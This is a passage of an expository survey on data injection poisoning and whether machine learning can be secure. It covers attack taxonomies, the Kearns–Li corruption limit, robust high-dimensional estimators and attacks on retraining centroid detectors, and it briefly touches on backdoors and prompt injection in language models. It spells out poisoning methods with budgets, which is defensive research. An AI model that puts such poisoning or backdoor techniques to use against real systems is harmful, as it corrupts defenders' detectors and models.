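# Data Injection Poisoning and Whether Machine Learning Can Be Secure Against an Adversary

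## What data injection is and what it would mean for learning to be secure

Data injection poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone adds crafted examples to the data a system learns from, so that the trained system fails in a way that suits the attacker. The attacker doesn't change the examples already collected, and often doesn't need to break into anything. A spammer can attempt it by emailing someone who trains a spam filter on incoming mail, and anyone can attempt it by publishing a web page that a company later collects as training text for a language model.

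Data injection is a form of poisoning, which is any deliberate corruption of training data. Poisoning belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) posed the general question in the title of their paper, *Can machine learning be secure?* The meaning of "secure" is largely open here, which is easiest to see by starting with how a program learns from examples.

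### How a program learns from examples

Much of the early work concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008), a doctoral dissertation that draws on the 2006 paper, considers a defender who wants to separate malicious inputs from benign ones, as a virus scanner or a network intrusion detector does. The defender starts with a training set. Each example pairs an input *x*, described by a list of measurements called features, with a label *y*, which is 1 for malicious inputs and 0 for benign ones. A false negative is a malicious input that the classifier labels benign, and a false positive is a benign input that it labels malicious.

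Learning then means searching a set of candidate classifiers for the one that fits the training set best. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake, and the most common procedure, regularised empirical risk minimisation, returns the classifier *f* with the smallest value of

Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λρ(*f*),

where the sum runs over all training examples. The second term is a penalty: ρ measures how complicated the classifier is, and λ sets how much that counts. Without the penalty the procedure tends to overfit, which means that it returns a classifier tailored to the training examples and poor on anything new. A look-up table of the training set would be the extreme case.

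A toy intrusion detector flags every connection that makes more requests per second than some threshold. Training picks the threshold with the lowest loss, which here is the number of mistakes, with no penalty term. The training set holds 90 benign connections, all at 10 requests a second, and 10 attacks, all at 50. Every threshold from 10 up to just under 50 has a loss of zero, and the procedure takes the midpoint, 30. Someone then adds eleven connections at 50 requests a second, which the defender's records list as benign. On the enlarged set, a threshold of 30 makes eleven mistakes, while a threshold of 50 makes only ten, the attacks it lets through. Minimising the loss therefore produces a detector that misses every attack at 50 requests a second, even though the software is working correctly.

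The defender already knows the training labels and wants low loss on future inputs, the test data. Training loss is a stand-in for that future loss. It works under what Barreno calls the stationarity assumption, that training and test data come from the same probability distribution. Network traffic and email already strain this assumption because they change over the months, and an attacker can break it on purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a later survey from the same circle of researchers, calls violations of stationarity the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms.

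Defenders keep a detector current through slow natural change by retraining it, which means adding recent inputs to the training set and fitting the classifier again. Outsiders can supply recent inputs, so retraining also gives them a way into the training set.

Large language models work on the same principle with a different loss. A language model is a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes them step by step to reduce the loss. During pretraining, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large text collection. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a typical pipeline in which developers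 first fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of exemplary answers, and then train it using people's comparisons of rival answers. Pretraining needs no handwritten labels because the label at each point in a text is the next token, so the person who writes a web page supplies both the inputs and the labels.

### What counts as injection

This report takes its definition of data injection from two surveys. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) defines injection as inserting adversarial inputs into the existing training data, and modification as altering that data directly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) defines injection more precisely, as an attack by someone who can add new data but has no access to the existing training data or the learning algorithm. Changing the algorithm itself is a separate category, called logic corruption.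 *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) ranks attackers by their access to the training set, from none, to reading, to adding, to modifying, and data injection corresponds to adding.

Other authors use the terms differently. In *GShield* (2025), a paper on training shared among many participants, "data injection" includes modifying specific samples. Vassilev and colleagues use "data poisoning" for both inserting and modifying data. Huang and colleagues contrast an "insertion model", in which the attacker has complete control over a few data points, with an "alteration model", in which the attacker can change any data point, but only slightly. Their insertion model allows the attacker to replace existing points as well as add new ones. Replacing an honest example removes evidence that would help counteract an added one, so a percentage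 from a replacement experiment does not carry over to pure injection without a correction.

Data injection is most often confused with label flipping. In the strict sense, which *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) follows, a label-flipping attacker changes the labels of existing examples and leaves the data alone. The eleven connections in the toy case also had false labels, but they were new examples, so that attack was injection. Many injecting attackers cannot choose labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a shared threat-intelligence service, but antivirus signatures or some other outside process determines their labels. Such an attacker needs a clean-label attack, in which every added example has a label that looks correct and the content is chosen to cause the harm. *SAGE* (2026) notes that clean-label poison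 survives an inspection that would immediately expose a flipped label.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to get it past a trained classifier, without changing the training data. For instance, a spammer might misspell the telltale words in a message. In practice, evasion and poisoning can overlap. The 2020 survey mentions attacks in which malicious traffic evades a detector and the detector then learns from that traffic as though it were legitimate, which makes the next attempt easier.

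Data injection is easily confused with indirect prompt injection, a newer attack in which the attacker plants text in a document or web page that a finished language model will read while doing a task. Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so the model may follow a command planted in the text. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the danger ends once the text is removed, whereas the effects of poisoned training data stay in the parameters. The same web page could be used for both attacks, depending on whether a model reads it during a task or a developer collects it for training.

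Backdoor attacks involve both stages. The attacker adds training examples that pair a chosen pattern, the trigger, with the behaviour they want, and later puts the trigger into an input to produce that behaviour. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Researchers usually measure them by attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs.

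### The 2006 question and its eight classes of attack

Attacks on learning systems predated the paper that Barreno and colleagues presented at AsiaCCS, a computer security conference, in 2006. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli date the field's start to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam message could fool simple filters. They credit the 2006 paper with taking a broader view by questioning whether machine learning was suitable for adversarial settings in general, classifying training-time and test-time attacks in one scheme, and sketching countermeasures.

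The scheme has three axes, which Barreno sets out in full. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which affect training, from exploratory attacks, which only exploit mistakes the classifier already makes. The second, security violation, is the kind of harm. An integrity violation lets harmful inputs through as false negatives, while an availability violation makes the system refuse or fail on legitimate inputs, usually as false positives. The third, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks on particular inputs to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of them, and Barreno treats it as a spectrum. Counting two options per axis gives eight classes of attack, all of which are possible against an intrusion detector.

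| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the detector to miss one chosen intrusion | Train the detector to block one protocol or destination |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the detector to miss any one of several intrusions | Train the detector to block legitimate traffic broadly |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen intrusion | Fake attacks from one innocent machine so that the detector blocks it |
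| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Try disguises on many intrusions until one passes | Fake attacks from many machines to disrupt traffic generally |

Data injection is a causative attack. In a targeted integrity attack, for example, the attacker already has a particular virus to deliver. While the defender is collecting traffic for the next round of training, the attacker sends harmless traffic that resembles the virus, so the retrained detector classifies similar traffic as harmless. In an indiscriminate integrity attack, the attacker has a payload and many known exploits that could carry it, so the mis-training only has to make the detector miss one of them.

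An availability attack instead makes the detector block legitimate traffic. The attacker sends real attack traffic that resembles legitimate traffic to some destination, and after retraining the detector blocks both. Barreno describes an attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a system that wrote blocking rules for network worms. An attacking machine first scanned the network so that Autograph would classify it as infected. It then sent packets that mimicked ordinary requests to one resource, and Autograph derived rules that blocked legitimate access. If the attacker imitates all sorts of traffic, the attack becomes indiscriminate, and the defender will likely give up on the detector. Barreno and others later carried out both targeted and indiscriminate attacks on a working spam filter.

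Poison for an integrity attack generally has to pass as benign, but poison for an availability attack can be correctly labeled malicious, and outsiders can easily produce malicious data. Huang and colleagues say they chose their attack on the spam filter for this reason. They thought it unrealistic to expect users to mark spam as legitimate mail, so they attacked availability with messages that users would mark as spam.

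Barreno also argues that causative attacks are in one sense the more fundamental threat to learning, because only a system that learns from data can be led to form a wrong model. Many systems that don't learn also perform badly on cleverly modified inputs.

Later authors kept the axes and added to them. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations to integrity and availability, to cover attackers who want to extract confidential information from a trained system. Vassilev and colleagues added misuse, a category for generative models in which the attacker wants to get around a developer's restrictions on a model's output. Biggio and Roli separated out error specificity, meaning whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. They warned that some authors call these two cases "targeted" and "indiscriminate", which clashes with the older use of those words. Below,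 "targeted" always refers to which inputs the attacker is after.

### The game between defender and attacker

Barreno models learning under attack as a game to analyze who wins, which a taxonomy of attacks does not show. Huang and colleagues later restated the game in slightly simpler notation. The causative version is as follows.

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure *H*, complete with its loss function, its penalty term and everything else that determines which classifier comes out.
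2. The attacker, who may know *H*, chooses two procedures. *A*(train) shapes the training data and *A*(eval) shapes the test data.
3. Training takes place. The defender obtains a training set that *A*(train) has influenced, and running *H* on it gives a classifier *f*.
4. Testing takes place. *A*(eval), which may make use of the training set and of *f* itself, shapes the inputs that the classifier now meets.
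5. Both players count the cost. A function *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*), *y*) assigns a number to each test input, given its true label and the classifier's verdict, and the total is the sum.

The exploratory game is the same except that it omits *A*(train), so the attacker does not influence the source of the training data. The cost function represents the other two axes of the taxonomy. It assigns high cost to false negatives in an integrity attack and to false positives in an availability attack. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs, while an indiscriminate attack spreads it out. Barreno mostly treats the game as zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, but concedes that real conflicts are rarely exactly zero-sum.

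The defender commits to a learning procedure *H* before the attacker responds, so the defender wants the *H* with the lowest loss under the worst possible response. In data injection, the attacker can only add up to *k* examples to the honest training data. In the toy case, *k* was eleven. If a missed intrusion carries a loss of 100 and a false alarm a loss of 1, and the next day brings ten attacks like the recorded ones, the poisoned detector's total loss is 1,000, while the clean detector's would have been zero.

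Real defenders retrain repeatedly, so there are many rounds instead of one. Huang and colleagues describe poisoning a detector of denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a target) on a backbone network. The detector learned a model of normal traffic from one week of data. During that week, an attacker who could see only the traffic at one entry point added spurious traffic, or chaff. An average increase of 10% in traffic on the network's links raised the share of later attacks that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%. In a slower variant, the attacker started with very little chaff and added more each week. The defender removed whatever the current detector flagged before training the next one, but enough chaff remained to shift what the detector treated as normal. Increases of 5% or 15% a week had a marked effect within a few weeks, while smaller ones took many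 weeks and were harder to notice.

That attack added traffic but no training examples, since each example was a time slot that existed anyway, so the researchers classified it under their alteration model. The lesson about repetition also applies to injection, though it does not always favour the attacker. The same group had earlier studied a simple detector that measures how far an input lies from the average of past data. If the defender never discards old data, the number of points an attacker must control grows exponentially with the distance the attacker wants to move that average. However, the detector also adapts less and less to legitimate changes in the data.

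### The four parts of a guarantee

Calling a learning system secure is a prediction about how this game will end. That prediction can be checked only if it specifies which attacker it covers, how large that attacker's budget is, which property survives the attack, and what other assumptions must hold.

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Designers can easily assume that the attacker knows less than they really do. Huang and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, and advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They are more willing to let a defender rely on keeping the training data private. White-box attackers know everything about the system, while black-box attackers know little and may only be able to send inputs and watch the results.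 An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows the defence and tries to get around it. A defence's success against older attacks is little evidence of how it would perform against an adaptive one.

The poison budget is the amount of data the attacker can add, expressed as a number of examples or as a share of the training set. A fixed number of examples becomes a smaller share as the training set grows. Accuracy on clean data alone is a poor guide to how a classifier will perform under attack. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack. In their example of two hypothetical classifiers, the one that is more accurate on clean data loses accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger, so a defender who expects attacks should prefer the other.

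Security against data injection could mean preserving a model's overall accuracy, its prediction on one particular input, or the absence of a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that a model with a backdoor can keep strong accuracy on clean test data, so a guarantee about average accuracy doesn't rule out a successful backdoor attack. The model must also remain useful. A detector that blocks all traffic regardless of its training data is immune to poisoning and keeps out every intruder, but it also blocks all legitimate traffic. Barreno expects a trade-off even in less extreme cases, since changes that help against the worst attack often reduce average performance.

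Assumptions cover everything else. One is usually that the honest data resembles what the system will encounter later. In robust statistics, which studies procedures whose results a small fraction of deviant data cannot change much, the assumption is that most of the data follows a known model. Some defences require examples that the defender knows are clean. Under such assumptions, a guarantee may be a theorem about a whole class of learning procedures, or a certificate, which is a proof that a given prediction or model property survives any attack within a stated budget. Experiments provide weaker assurance because they cover only the attacks that somebody tried. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the learning algorithms now widely used lack the formal security proofs that cryptographers can offer for some of theirs, and that most protective measures are used because they seem to work.

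The toy detector is simple enough to have a complete guarantee. Suppose an attacker knows the data and the procedure and can add up to nine examples with any content and any labels, but cannot change the original hundred. The detector will still catch future attacks, assuming they run at 50 requests a second like the recorded ones. Any threshold of 50 or more misses the ten recorded attacks, so its loss is at least ten. A threshold of 30 is right about all the original examples and can be wrong only about the added ones, so its loss is at most nine. The procedure minimises the loss, so it must choose a threshold below 50.

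Shortening all this to "the detector is secure" would leave out nearly everything a buyer needs to know, because a change to any one of the four parts makes the claim false. With a budget of eleven examples instead of nine, the attack described earlier succeeds. If the budget stays at nine but the attacker can relabel existing examples, six changes are enough, because with six of the ten recorded attacks marked benign, a threshold of 30 makes six mistakes and a threshold of 50 makes only four. A single added example is enough to damage availability. One connection at 12 requests a second, labeled "malicious", lowers the threshold from 30 to 11, and the detector then blocks a legitimate customer who makes 25 requests a second, although it still catches every attack covered by the guarantee. And if the next intruder slows down to 20 requests a second, the original detector lets him in without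 any poisoning.

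## Theorems on how much corrupted data a learner can withstand

The toy intrusion detector withstands nine added examples but fails with eleven. With exactly ten, thresholds of 30 and 50 make ten mistakes each, so the training data no longer distinguish the right one. It is no coincidence that the honest data also contain ten attacks. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) proved that every learning procedure faces a tie of this kind once the attacker's share of the data is large enough, and they calculated how large it must be.

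### The Kearns–Li limit

Kearns and Li used a model of learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, now usually called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An unknown probability distribution generates the inputs, and one rule from a known set of candidates gives the true labels. Whatever the distribution is, the learner must find, with high probability, a rule whose error on future inputs from that distribution is below a chosen level ε. In 1985 Valiant added malicious errors to the model. Each time the learner asks for an example, with probability β it receives one composed by an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state.

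This attacker replaces honest examples, but the ones replaced are chosen at random, so the remaining honest examples are still a fair sample. The learner cannot distinguish the result from an honest data set to which someone has added examples until they make up a share β of the whole. Unlike most results about replacement, the limit therefore applies unchanged to data injection.

The argument requires two candidate rules, A and B, that disagree only on one kind of input, which makes up a share ε of the honest data. Rule A labels this input malicious, and rule B labels it benign.

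1. Suppose A is true. Honest copies of the disputed input, labeled malicious, make up (1−β)ε of the training set. The attacker spends the whole budget on further copies labeled benign, which make up β.
2. Suppose instead that B is true. Now the honest copies carry the label benign and make up (1−β)ε, while the attacker's copies carry the label malicious and make up β.
3. The two training sets have the same composition when β = (1−β)ε, which rearranges to β = ε/(1+ε).

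At that point the learner receives the same data whichever rule is true. Whatever label it assigns to the disputed input, it is wrong in one of the two cases, with error ε. Collecting more data doesn't help, because a larger training set has the same composition. A faster computer doesn't help either. The same argument covers an attacker whose budget is above the limit, since the attacker can use the surplus to submit clean examples.

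A learner that must keep its error below 5% therefore cannot tolerate an attacker who controls 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, of the data. For a target of 1%, the limit is about 0.99%. The attacker has to add one example for each honest example of the disputed kind. If 5% of 10,000 honest examples are of that kind, 500 additions are enough. In the toy case, 10 of the 100 connections were disputed, so the tie came at ten additions, which is 10/110 or 9.1% of the enlarged set.

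The published proof uses four inputs instead of one, because Kearns and Li count errors on positive and negative examples separately. The set of candidate rules must contain two rules that agree on at least one positive and one negative input, and each must label as positive some input that the other labels as negative. Almost any set of rules worth learning from meets this condition.

The attacker in the Kearns–Li argument does damage by putting every false label on the disputed input. If labels are instead wrong at random, learners can tolerate an error rate of nearly one half, as Dana Angluin and Philip Laird had shown for some sets of rules. With 30% random errors, 70% of the labels on the disputed input are still right, and a large sample makes the majority clear.

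Learners that train on only one class of example tolerate less corruption. Kearns and Li considered rules that accept an input only if certain yes-or-no features have particular values. With *n* features and a target error of ε, a learner that sees only positive examples can tolerate corruption of less than ε/(*n*−1) of its data. For 101 features and a target error of 5%, that is 0.05%, or one example in 2,000. The limit is this low because 5% of the honest data can be spread over a hundred rare but legitimate inputs, and the attacker only has to make one illegitimate input as common as each of those. This is uncomfortable for anyone building a detector from normal traffic alone, though the result concerns the worst distribution, which the traffic on a given network may not match.

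Kearns and Li showed that picking the rule with the fewest disagreements on a large enough sample works as long as β is below ε/4, which is 1.25% for a target error of 5%. Finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* later established how many examples a learner needs when the attacker's share is closer to the general limit. If the share is Δ below the limit, the learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + *d*/Δ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *d* measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is. For a target error of 5%, cutting Δ from one percentage point to a tenth of a point raises the first term from 500 to 50,000.

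The theory is fairly reassuring about attackers who control little of the data. Given enough data, an attacker who controls 0.1% of it cannot push the average error of the fewest-disagreements rule above about 0.4%. But that is an average over all inputs. An attacker may care about only one input, and that case needs separate theorems.

The tie also depends on two conditions that a defender may be able to remove. The first is that the defender has no independent reason to rule out B. If they have one, the limit doesn't apply. The second is that the attacker can add false labels. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) studies a model where the attacker may add any number of examples, but each must carry its true label. The true rule then fits the whole training set, so no false rule can fit it better. A learner that returns any candidate that fits every example also keeps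 its ordinary PAC guarantee, because that candidate fits all the honest examples too. However, the true rule has to be among the candidates, and nobody can check this for a spam filter or an image classifier.

### Attackers who choose what to corrupt

An attacker who injects data cannot choose which honest examples to destroy. Until recently, theorists had said little about how much this restriction helps the defender. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared Valiant's malicious errors with "nasty" ones, where the attacker sees the entire honest data set before choosing which examples to overwrite.

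With unlimited computing, the difference between malicious and nasty errors hardly matters, since a brute-force search for the rule with the fewest disagreements gets the error down to the order of the noise rate in both models. Blanc and colleagues therefore studied efficient algorithms, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They found that the two models are essentially equivalent if the algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs. Any set of rules that can be learned efficiently under malicious errors at some rate can also be learned efficiently under nasty errors at the same rate, with about 1% more error.

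The answer is very different if the distribution is fixed and known. For any ratio, say 1,000, there is a set of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn well under malicious errors at some rate, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty errors at a thousandth of that rate. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. Preventing an attacker from changing existing data can therefore, in principle, greatly increase the error rate a learner can withstand. But Blanc and colleagues constructed these rules for the proof from pseudorandom functions and error-correcting codes, so the result isn't evidence of a similar gap in any ordinary classifier.

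The gap is at most a factor of two for a broad family of algorithms that ignore contradictions, meaning that if the training set contains the same input twice with opposite labels, the pair has no effect on the result. This limit doesn't hold for the specially built rules because a cleverer algorithm can learn from such a pair. At least one of the two examples must come from the attacker, which reveals something about the attacker's behaviour.

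Seeing the honest data before acting helps an attacker less than one might expect. Blanc and colleagues relied on another 2025 result, by Blanc and Valiant, that noise from an attacker who sees the data is no harder to handle than noise from one who must commit in advance. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample. The defender needs comparable amounts of data against either kind of attacker, after a small adjustment to the share the attacker controls. Keeping the training data private therefore helps the defender little in these settings, although even the attacker who commits in advance is assumed to know the distribution the data come from.

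### The mean, the median and many dimensions

PAC theory concerns labels. Robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, starts with the simpler task of estimating the centre of a set of measurements when some of them are bad. The ordinary mean fails at this because one sufficiently large value can move it arbitrarily far. The median, the middle value in sorted order, is much more resistant. If an attacker adds 999 values of any size to 1,000 honest ones, the median will still lie within the range of the honest values.

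Statisticians measure this difference with the breakdown point, roughly the share of the data that an attacker must control to make an estimate arbitrarily bad. It is one half for the median and effectively zero for the mean. A high breakdown point only rules out unlimited error, though, and an estimate can still be badly wrong when the attacker controls well under that share.

Suppose the honest values follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker adds 53 enormous values to 1,000 honest ones, so that about 5% of the data is corrupted. The median moves up by about 0.07. If the added values are all a million, the mean moves to about 50,000.

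No estimator can do much better than the median here. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) prove this in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* with an argument that closely resembles Kearns and Li's. If the centres of two Gaussians are a distance of order ε apart, an attacker who contributes a share ε of the data can add different noise to each so that the two mixtures are identical. No amount of data then reveals which centre is the true one, so an error of order ε is unavoidable. The attacker in this proof only adds points, without looking at the honest ones. This is Huber's contamination model, the classical version of data injection. Diakonikolas and Kane mostly work with a stronger attacker, who inspects the sample and replaces up to a share ε of it with arbitrary points. Defences that withstand this attacker also withstand an injector whose points make up the same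 share of the final dataset.

Real inputs have many features, and the obvious extension of the median is to take the median of each feature separately. Each feature's estimate is then off by about ε, and by the Pythagorean theorem the errors across *d* features combine into a total distance of about ε√*d*. With 1% poison and 10,000 features, the estimate can be a standard deviation away from the truth.

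Throwing out obvious outliers and averaging the rest fails in the same way. In 10,000 dimensions, a clean Gaussian point typically lies about √10,000 = 100 standard deviations from the centre, because small deviations in every feature add up. An attacker can therefore place points 100 standard deviations away, all in the same direction, and none will be unusually far from the centre. If these points make up 1% of the data, they shift the mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1 standard deviation.

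An estimator called the Tukey median avoids this by checking every direction at once, but computing it exactly is intractable in general. For decades, the robust estimators that could be computed in practice got worse with every added feature. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, found a way to avoid both problems at about the same time as another group. They observed that if a few points shift the mean a long way, they must also increase the variance in some direction. The points above at distance 100 shift the mean by only 1, but they raise the variance along their own direction from 1 to about 100. One version of the method, the filter, uses this as follows.

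1. Find the direction in which the data have the largest variance.
2. If that variance is about what honest data would produce, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove points that lie too far out along that direction, and start again.

Each pass removes some of the corrupted points and almost none of the clean ones. Corrupted points that remain after the last pass cannot increase the data's variance much in any direction, so they cannot move the mean much either.

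For a Gaussian whose centre and spread are both unknown, the error grows as ε log^(3/2)(1/ε), which is only slightly faster than ε and does not depend on the number of features. The method needs on the order of *d*²/ε² examples, where *d* is the number of features, again ignoring logarithms. With 1,000 features and 1% poison, that is ten billion examples. The first analysis required *d*³, and *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) reduced this to *d*², which is essentially the best possible. The paper also refined the algorithms to tolerate much larger shares of poison and reported state-of-the-art results on synthetic and real data.

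According to *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026), the effect of corrupted data on an estimate can be treated as independent of dimension only when data are plentiful. The paper examines how far an estimate moves when someone corrupts a share η of a sample of *n* points with *d* features. Even the weakest attacker it considers can cause a movement of order √(η*d*/*n*), and a stronger one can add a further movement of order η. With 1,000 features and 1% corruption, the first term is about 0.1 for a sample of 1,000 and falls to 0.01, the size of the second, only at a sample of 100,000.

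All of these guarantees depend on assumptions about the honest data. Diakonikolas and Kane give the smallest error, up to constant factors, that any method can achieve under three such assumptions.

| Assumption about the honest data | Smallest achievable error | With 1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction | ε | 0.01 |
| Same spread, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | ε√log(1/ε) | about 0.02 |
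| Variance of at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.1σ |

The weaker the assumptions about honest data, the more freedom the attacker has. If honest data are strictly Gaussian, a cluster of far-off points is suspicious. But if the defender knows only that the variance is bounded, the cluster might be a genuine rare group, and a method that removes it could be throwing out honest data. With no assumptions, nothing useful can be proved. Nobody has a trustworthy description of all honest email or web text, and this seems to me to reflect the nature of the data more than a gap in the mathematics.

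### A detector that retrains on what it accepts

The theorems so far concern a single round of training, but the simple detector mentioned earlier, which compares each input with the mean of past data, keeps learning. In the version that Barreno and colleagues analysed, the detector accepts a point if it lies within a fixed radius *R* of the mean, adds only accepted points to the training set, and then recomputes the mean. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the first analysis of this detector to work by Nelson in 2005 and by Nelson and Joseph in 2006.

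The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular intrusion that lies far outside the sphere. The detector would reject points near the intrusion, so the attacker's best move is to submit a point just inside the boundary, on the line from the mean to the intrusion. The mean shifts slightly towards the intrusion and the sphere moves with it, so the attacker can place the next point a little further out.

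If the detector started with *N* honest points and keeps everything, the *k*th added point moves the mean by about *R*/(*N*+*k*). The steps get shorter as the data accumulate, and after *k* of them the mean has moved about *R* ln(1 + *k*/*N*). To move it a distance *D*, the attacker therefore needs about

*N*(e^(*D*/*R*) − 1)

points. With *N* = 1,000 and *D* = 3*R*, that is about 19,100. The sphere then just reaches an intrusion that was originally 4*R* from the centre.

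An attacker needs more points to shift the detector in fewer retrainings. In a version of the model with no honest starting data, Barreno and colleagues' formula gives 27 points for a shift of three radii if the detector retrains only four times, and 11 if it retrains after every point.

A detector that keeps all its data adapts slowly to legitimate changes, so operators usually limit how much it keeps. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyzes how this limit affects security. Suppose the detector holds *N* points and each new point replaces an average one. The attacker still only adds data, but the detector now discards legitimate points that would have helped hold the mean in place. Each attack point therefore moves the mean by *R*/*N*, however long the attack has been going on, and the attacker needs only *N* × *D*/*R* points. In the same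 example, that is 3,000 points instead of 19,100.

Dropping a random point gives the same result on average, and dropping the oldest is no safer. Kloft and Laskov had some hope for a fourth policy, dropping the point closest to the new one, because it preserves variety in the data. In simulations the attack still progressed steadily, and in high dimensions it went faster than against the average-point policy. They then tried the attack on real web requests recorded at a German research institute, with 250 training points and one exploit from each of 20 classes, and it again progressed steadily. They proposed hiding the poison in the body of a type of request that normally has no body, where servers are supposed to ignore it.

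All these figures assume that every new point comes from the attacker. Kloft and Laskov's most encouraging theorem drops that assumption and shows that if the attacker supplies only a share ν of the incoming points, the average displacement never exceeds ν/(1−ν) radii, no matter how long the attack lasts. Each attack point moves the mean outward by an amount proportional to the radius *R*, and each honest point pulls it back in proportion to the distance *D* it has already moved. The two effects cancel when ν*R* = (1−ν)*D*. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the mean by only about a twentieth of a radius on average, and moving it by three radii takes at least 75%. Solving for ν, with *D* measured in radii, gives *D*/(1+*D*), which has the same form as the Kearns–Li limit.

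That theorem assumes that all honest points still update the mean, even those outside the shifted sphere. A real detector would reject those points, so they would no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false alarm rate and, if it exceeds a set level, restore a safe state and suspend learning. With that level at 1%, the limit on how far an attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the mean rises only from about 0.053 to 0.063 radii. The operator must be able to recognise false alarms, which requires a source of correct labels that the attacker doesn't control.

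Kloft and Laskov doubt that there is a single answer to whether machine learning is secure. They argue that experiments cannot establish security, because it concerns what might happen rather than what happens on average, and that useful proofs must address specific attacks on specific algorithms. The contrast between 19,100 points, 3,000 points and no feasible number for nearly the same detector supports their argument about proofs.

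### Prediction from expert advice

Every guarantee so far requires some honest data, but Barreno and colleagues point to a line of research that does not. A forecaster makes a long series of predictions and hears advice from several experts before each one. The experts may be people, fixed rules or other learning programs. After each prediction, the forecaster learns the right answer. The aim is to do almost as well as the best expert on every possible sequence, including one that an attacker has designed entirely.

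The Weighted Majority Algorithm, by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, describes an algorithm that predicts by taking a weighted vote among experts. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm picks the answer with more total weight behind it. Once the right answer is known, the algorithm halves the weight of each expert who was wrong.

Whenever the forecaster makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, so the total falls by at least a quarter. With *K* experts, the total after *M* mistakes is at most *K*(3/4)^*M*. An expert who has made *m* mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)^*m*, which cannot exceed the total. It follows that

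*M* ≤ 2.41(*m* + log₂*K*).

If the best of 16 experts makes ten mistakes, the forecaster makes at most 33. The proof does not assume that the data follow a probability distribution or that any share of them is honest, so an attacker cannot invalidate the bound by changing the distribution over time.

The factor of 2.41 is a weakness when even the best expert errs often. A forecaster can remove it by choosing an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and reducing the weights more gently. The usual measure of performance is regret, the forecaster's total number of mistakes minus the best expert's. With *K* experts and *T* rounds, the expected regret of the randomised version is at most √(*T* ln *K*/2). For 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 118 mistakes, or 1.2% of the predictions, and the percentage falls as the number of rounds grows.

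A low-regret guarantee is weak if every expert is bad. If the best of the 16 is wrong 4,000 times out of 10,000, the guarantee allows the forecaster about 4,118 mistakes. Poisoning can easily produce this situation, for example when the experts are 16 anomaly detectors that all retrain on the same traffic. An attacker who shifts all of them towards accepting the same intrusion leaves the forecaster with no good expert to follow. This simple form of regret also counts all mistakes equally, although a single missed intrusion may be all the attacker wanted.

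The forecaster also has to learn the right answer after each round. If the attacker supplies that answer, the algorithm will shift its weight to the experts that agree with the attacker. A defender with trustworthy feedback can make the guarantee more useful by including at least one expert that the attacker cannot influence, such as handwritten rules or a detector trained once on vetted data and then frozen. The forecaster's expected number of mistakes then exceeds that expert's by at most the regret bound, however badly the others have been poisoned.

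## Theorems on single targets and on finding hidden behaviour

Most of the limits in the previous section concern average error. But a spam filter that is 99.9% accurate still misclassifies one message in a thousand, which is enough for a fraudster who can choose that message. Such an attacker picks the target first and designs the poisoned data around it, so the defender needs to know how many inputs would be vulnerable if each could have its own attack.

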